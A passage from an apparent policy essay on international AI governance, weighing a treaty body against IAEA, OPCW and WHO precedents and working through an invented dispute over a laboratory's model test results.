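- Private developers. Companies own the leading models, whereas a treaty binds states. This seems the easiest objection to answer, because OPCW inspectors already visit private chemical factories under national laws that the convention requires. The companies' hold over expertise is a bigger problem, since inspectors may depend on them for data and for recruits.
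- Copyable software. A trained model is a file. A thief who takes uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, but one who copies a file leaves the original in place. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no inspector can retrieve it. Control therefore has to come before or during training, or depend on how well the developer guards the file.
- Fast change. The IAEA's yardstick of 25 kg of uranium-235 has lasted for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed limit gets weaker every year. MIRI would let the Director-General change some limits at once, for up to 30 days without the council's approval. That is a lot of power to delegate to one official.
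- Commercial secrets. To judge a model, inspectors may need its code and training data, which competitors and spies would pay a great deal for. MIRI would have them look at the data under supervision and log each access. Nuclear inspectors see secret designs too, but nobody can build an enrichment plant overnight from what an inspector remembers. A stolen model works as soon as it is on a suitable computer.

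The objection about copying is the strongest, because a body could count every chip correctly and still not know who has a dangerous model. Danger is also harder to define for a model than for uranium. Laboratories in different countries can test whether uranium is enriched to 60 per cent and get nearly the same answer, but whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends on the test, the person and the tools that person has. On this point the WHO is a closer comparison than the IAEA, because the WHO's Director-General must judge uncertain evidence quickly and persuade governments to act on it.

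The IAEA began with few powers and gained more after failures in Iraq and North Korea. MIRI notes that the agency was already a decade old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a larger task, and that AI has no such agency to build on. A modest body with trained staff might therefore be worth having even if governments are not ready to give it much authority. Waiting for a failure before creating one is risky because the first serious failure may do too much damage.

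### Who would contest the standards

The United States would object that foreign officials must not write rules for Americans. Kratsios told the Security Council that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf". Many developing countries would object that rich states were setting the rules before anyone else could catch up. Companies would complain about the cost, and campaign groups would complain that the companies had written the rules.

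A narrow mandate would help with the first complaint. The body could cover only a short list of dangers, such as biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and loss of control over a model, and leave privacy, jobs and speech to national governments. Amodei similarly suggests narrow agreements. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, also doubts that a single agency could deal with the variety of problems AI raises, and would update existing UN institutions instead. But a narrow mandate would leave out what most of the world asked for in Geneva and Bridgetown, and the body could not address new dangers until its members agreed to add them.

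Governments might also want a right to opt out of particular standards, as they have under the International Health Regulations. Opt-outs would weaken AI standards much more than they weaken health rules, because the leading AI companies are in so few countries. If the United States alone rejected a testing standard, it would not apply to most of the companies it was meant to cover. An opt-out therefore makes more sense for details, such as the format of a report, than for the duty to test.

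International bodies usually answer developing countries' concerns by offering to share a technology's benefits. The IAEA's founders promised help with civilian nuclear power, and an AI body could offer computing time, training and tests in local languages. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processors, and Guterres wants about $3 billion to start a fund, though no donor has come forward. The offer has to be concrete, or it may stall as the vaccine-sharing part of the WHO's pandemic agreement has. Sharing computing power also creates a problem specific to AI, because some of the computing power that helps a hospital can also help train a dangerous model. The body would therefore have to monitor the chips it had given away.

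### Who would contest verification

Laboratories and their home governments would resist verification most. The laboratories would cite trade secrets, and the governments would say that inspectors from rival states might steal a model or learn how to attack it. This fear is reasonable, and Iran has voiced a similar one about inspectors visiting its bombed nuclear sites.

Independent evaluators would make spying less likely and findings easier to believe. The body could accredit specialist organisations, forbid them to take money from the companies they test, and let a laboratory reject individual evaluators who had worked for a competitor. The evaluators should be trustees in Majone's sense, with fixed terms and a budget that depends less on one large contributor than the OPCW's does.

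However, few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them have worked for the laboratories or hope to. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might leave no competent evaluators. Secrecy is another problem, because outsiders cannot check the reasoning of evaluators who publish only a grade. Buchanan and Keohane would see this as a reason for distrust. As a compromise, evaluators could publish the method and the result but keep the model's weaknesses confidential for a few months while the developer repairs them.

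China's position would matter as much as that of the United States. Congress would not accept inspectors who could enter laboratories in California but not in Beijing, and China would not accept the reverse. Remote checks on chips might be easier to agree on than visits, because they would reveal less about a laboratory's research.

### Who would contest the power to convene

The power to call a meeting could be the most contentious of the three, even though it sounds the mildest. Before a meeting is called, somebody has to find that a named company's model has crossed the threshold. The company's home government would worry that this finding could hurt the share price and reveal to rivals how advanced the model is. Other governments would object if the meeting were called late, as critics of the WHO did over COVID-19.

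The members could let the Director-General alone call the meeting, require a vote, or make the meeting automatic once a test gives a certain result. A vote protects the accused state but allows delay, as the IAEA's handling of Iran showed. An automatic rule prevents bargaining over timing, but governments would fight over the design of the test instead, and a badly chosen test would produce false alarms until governments stopped attending.

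The best combination seems to be a meeting that happens automatically and a vote on any more serious step. States lose little by attending, and they keep control over whether to restrict a model. The vote could use chambers like the Seabed Authority's. States that host frontier laboratories might form one chamber and states without them another, and a majority of either could block a decision. This would address the American fear of being outvoted by a majority like the one that passed the Russian draft. But there might be only two or three host states, so this arrangement would give them something close to a veto over findings about their own companies.

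Thresholds also need regular review because a test that is hard today may be easy in a year. If thresholds lapsed unless members renewed them, a reluctant government could end one by refusing to agree. It would be safer to keep the old threshold in force until members adopt a new one.

### An invented dispute under a treaty body

Suppose Larkfield, an imaginary laboratory in the imaginary state of Ostria, has trained a new model. Ostria belongs to a treaty body, and a model meets that body's threshold if it can break into a well-defended test network without human help in at least half of its attempts.

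1. Larkfield reports the model, as Ostrian law requires. The body's evaluators run the test 40 times and the model succeeds 24 times, or 60 per cent.
2. The Director-General informs Ostria, and the treaty bars Larkfield from releasing the model for 30 days.
3. Ostria disputes the finding. Its own institute also ran 40 attempts, and the model succeeded only 16 times, or 40 per cent. Ostria says that the evaluators gave the model more time and better software than a real attacker would have.

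Both results are uncertain because 40 attempts are few. The usual margin of error for the first is about 15 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.15

The true rate could therefore be between 45 and 75 per cent on the evaluators' figures, and between 25 and 55 per cent on Ostria's. Both ranges include the threshold, so an honest expert could defend either side. More attempts would narrow the ranges but could not settle how good the software should be, because that is a judgment about attackers.

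4. A panel takes over, with one evaluator chosen by Ostria, one by the body and a third by the first two. They agree on the software and run 400 attempts. The model succeeds in 224, or 56 per cent, with a margin of about 5 points. It is above the threshold.
5. Ostria still objects, so the body's council of 20 states votes on whether to extend the ban on release until Larkfield adds safeguards. Twelve vote for, five against, and three abstain.
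6. Whether this is enough depends on the voting rule. Twelve is 71 per cent of the votes for and against, but only 60 per cent of all members. The decision would pass under the two-thirds rule of the OPCW's Conference and fail under the one that its Executive Council uses.

If the decision passes, Ostria has a legal duty to keep the model off the market. It may comply, since it chose one of the evaluators. If it refuses, the other members can call this a breach without proving that the model is dangerous, much as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea. They could then restrict trade or go to the Security Council, where an ally of Ostria might use its veto. The whole procedure may have taken two months, and in that time a competitor elsewhere may have released a similar model.

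### The same dispute in a network without a treaty

Now suppose that Ostria belongs only to a network of national AI institutes.

1. Larkfield lets Ostria's institute test the model under a voluntary agreement, and allows another member's institute to do so as well.
2. The Ostrian institute reports 40 per cent and the foreign one 60 per cent.
3. Ostria's government tells its institute not to endorse the higher figure. The network has no vote that could overrule it, so it can publish both results or neither.
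4. Scientists from the two institutes repeat the test together and get 56 per cent, provided that Larkfield still gives them access.
5. Each government decides alone what to do. Two large countries refuse to let public agencies buy the model until Larkfield adds safeguards.

Larkfield might give in within weeks, because it wants these customers and a fight would frighten others away. No parliament has to ratify anything, and Ostria cannot complain that foreigners outvoted it. This could well be faster than the treaty procedure. But it depends on Larkfield's goodwill at two points, and the company could withdraw the model from testing after the first bad result. If most of its customers are in Ostria or its army, the foreign refusal will cost it little. Smaller countries that buy from Larkfield would have no say, although a failure could hurt them too.

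### The same dispute with Ostria outside

If Ostria never joined the treaty, Larkfield would have no duty to report its model, and the body might first hear of it from a journalist or an intelligence service. The body's evaluators could test only the version on sale, in which safeguards block most attacks. If that version succeeded in 10 of 40 attempts, or 25 per cent, the body would record the model as well below the threshold, even though Larkfield kept a version without safeguards that might be far above it.

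The members could still meet and ask Ostria for an explanation. Ostria would answer, as the United States does about seabed mining, that a treaty does not bind states outside it. Ostria would have a better case than the United States, because no old and widely accepted principle makes AI the common heritage of humankind, as one does for the seabed.

The members would then have to rely on trade restrictions, such as closing their markets to Larkfield or ending chip sales to Ostria, as Trager and colleagues propose. MIRI's draft goes further by barring non-members from owning, without supervision, AI chips that could lead to superintelligence. It also requires members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent its development in non-member countries. These threats might work against a small country that imports its chips. They would be nearly useless if Ostria were the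 United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and they would give any large power outside the treaty a strong reason to denounce the body as a cartel.

A network could do slightly better in this case because a company can cooperate even when its government does not, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the Paris Call. Larkfield could invite foreign institutes to test the version without safeguards and publish their findings. It might do so to reassure customers or to embarrass a less careful competitor. But Ostria could forbid this on security grounds, much as the US government kept foreigners away from Anthropic's two most capable models. The foreign institutes could then test only the public version, like the treaty body's evaluators.
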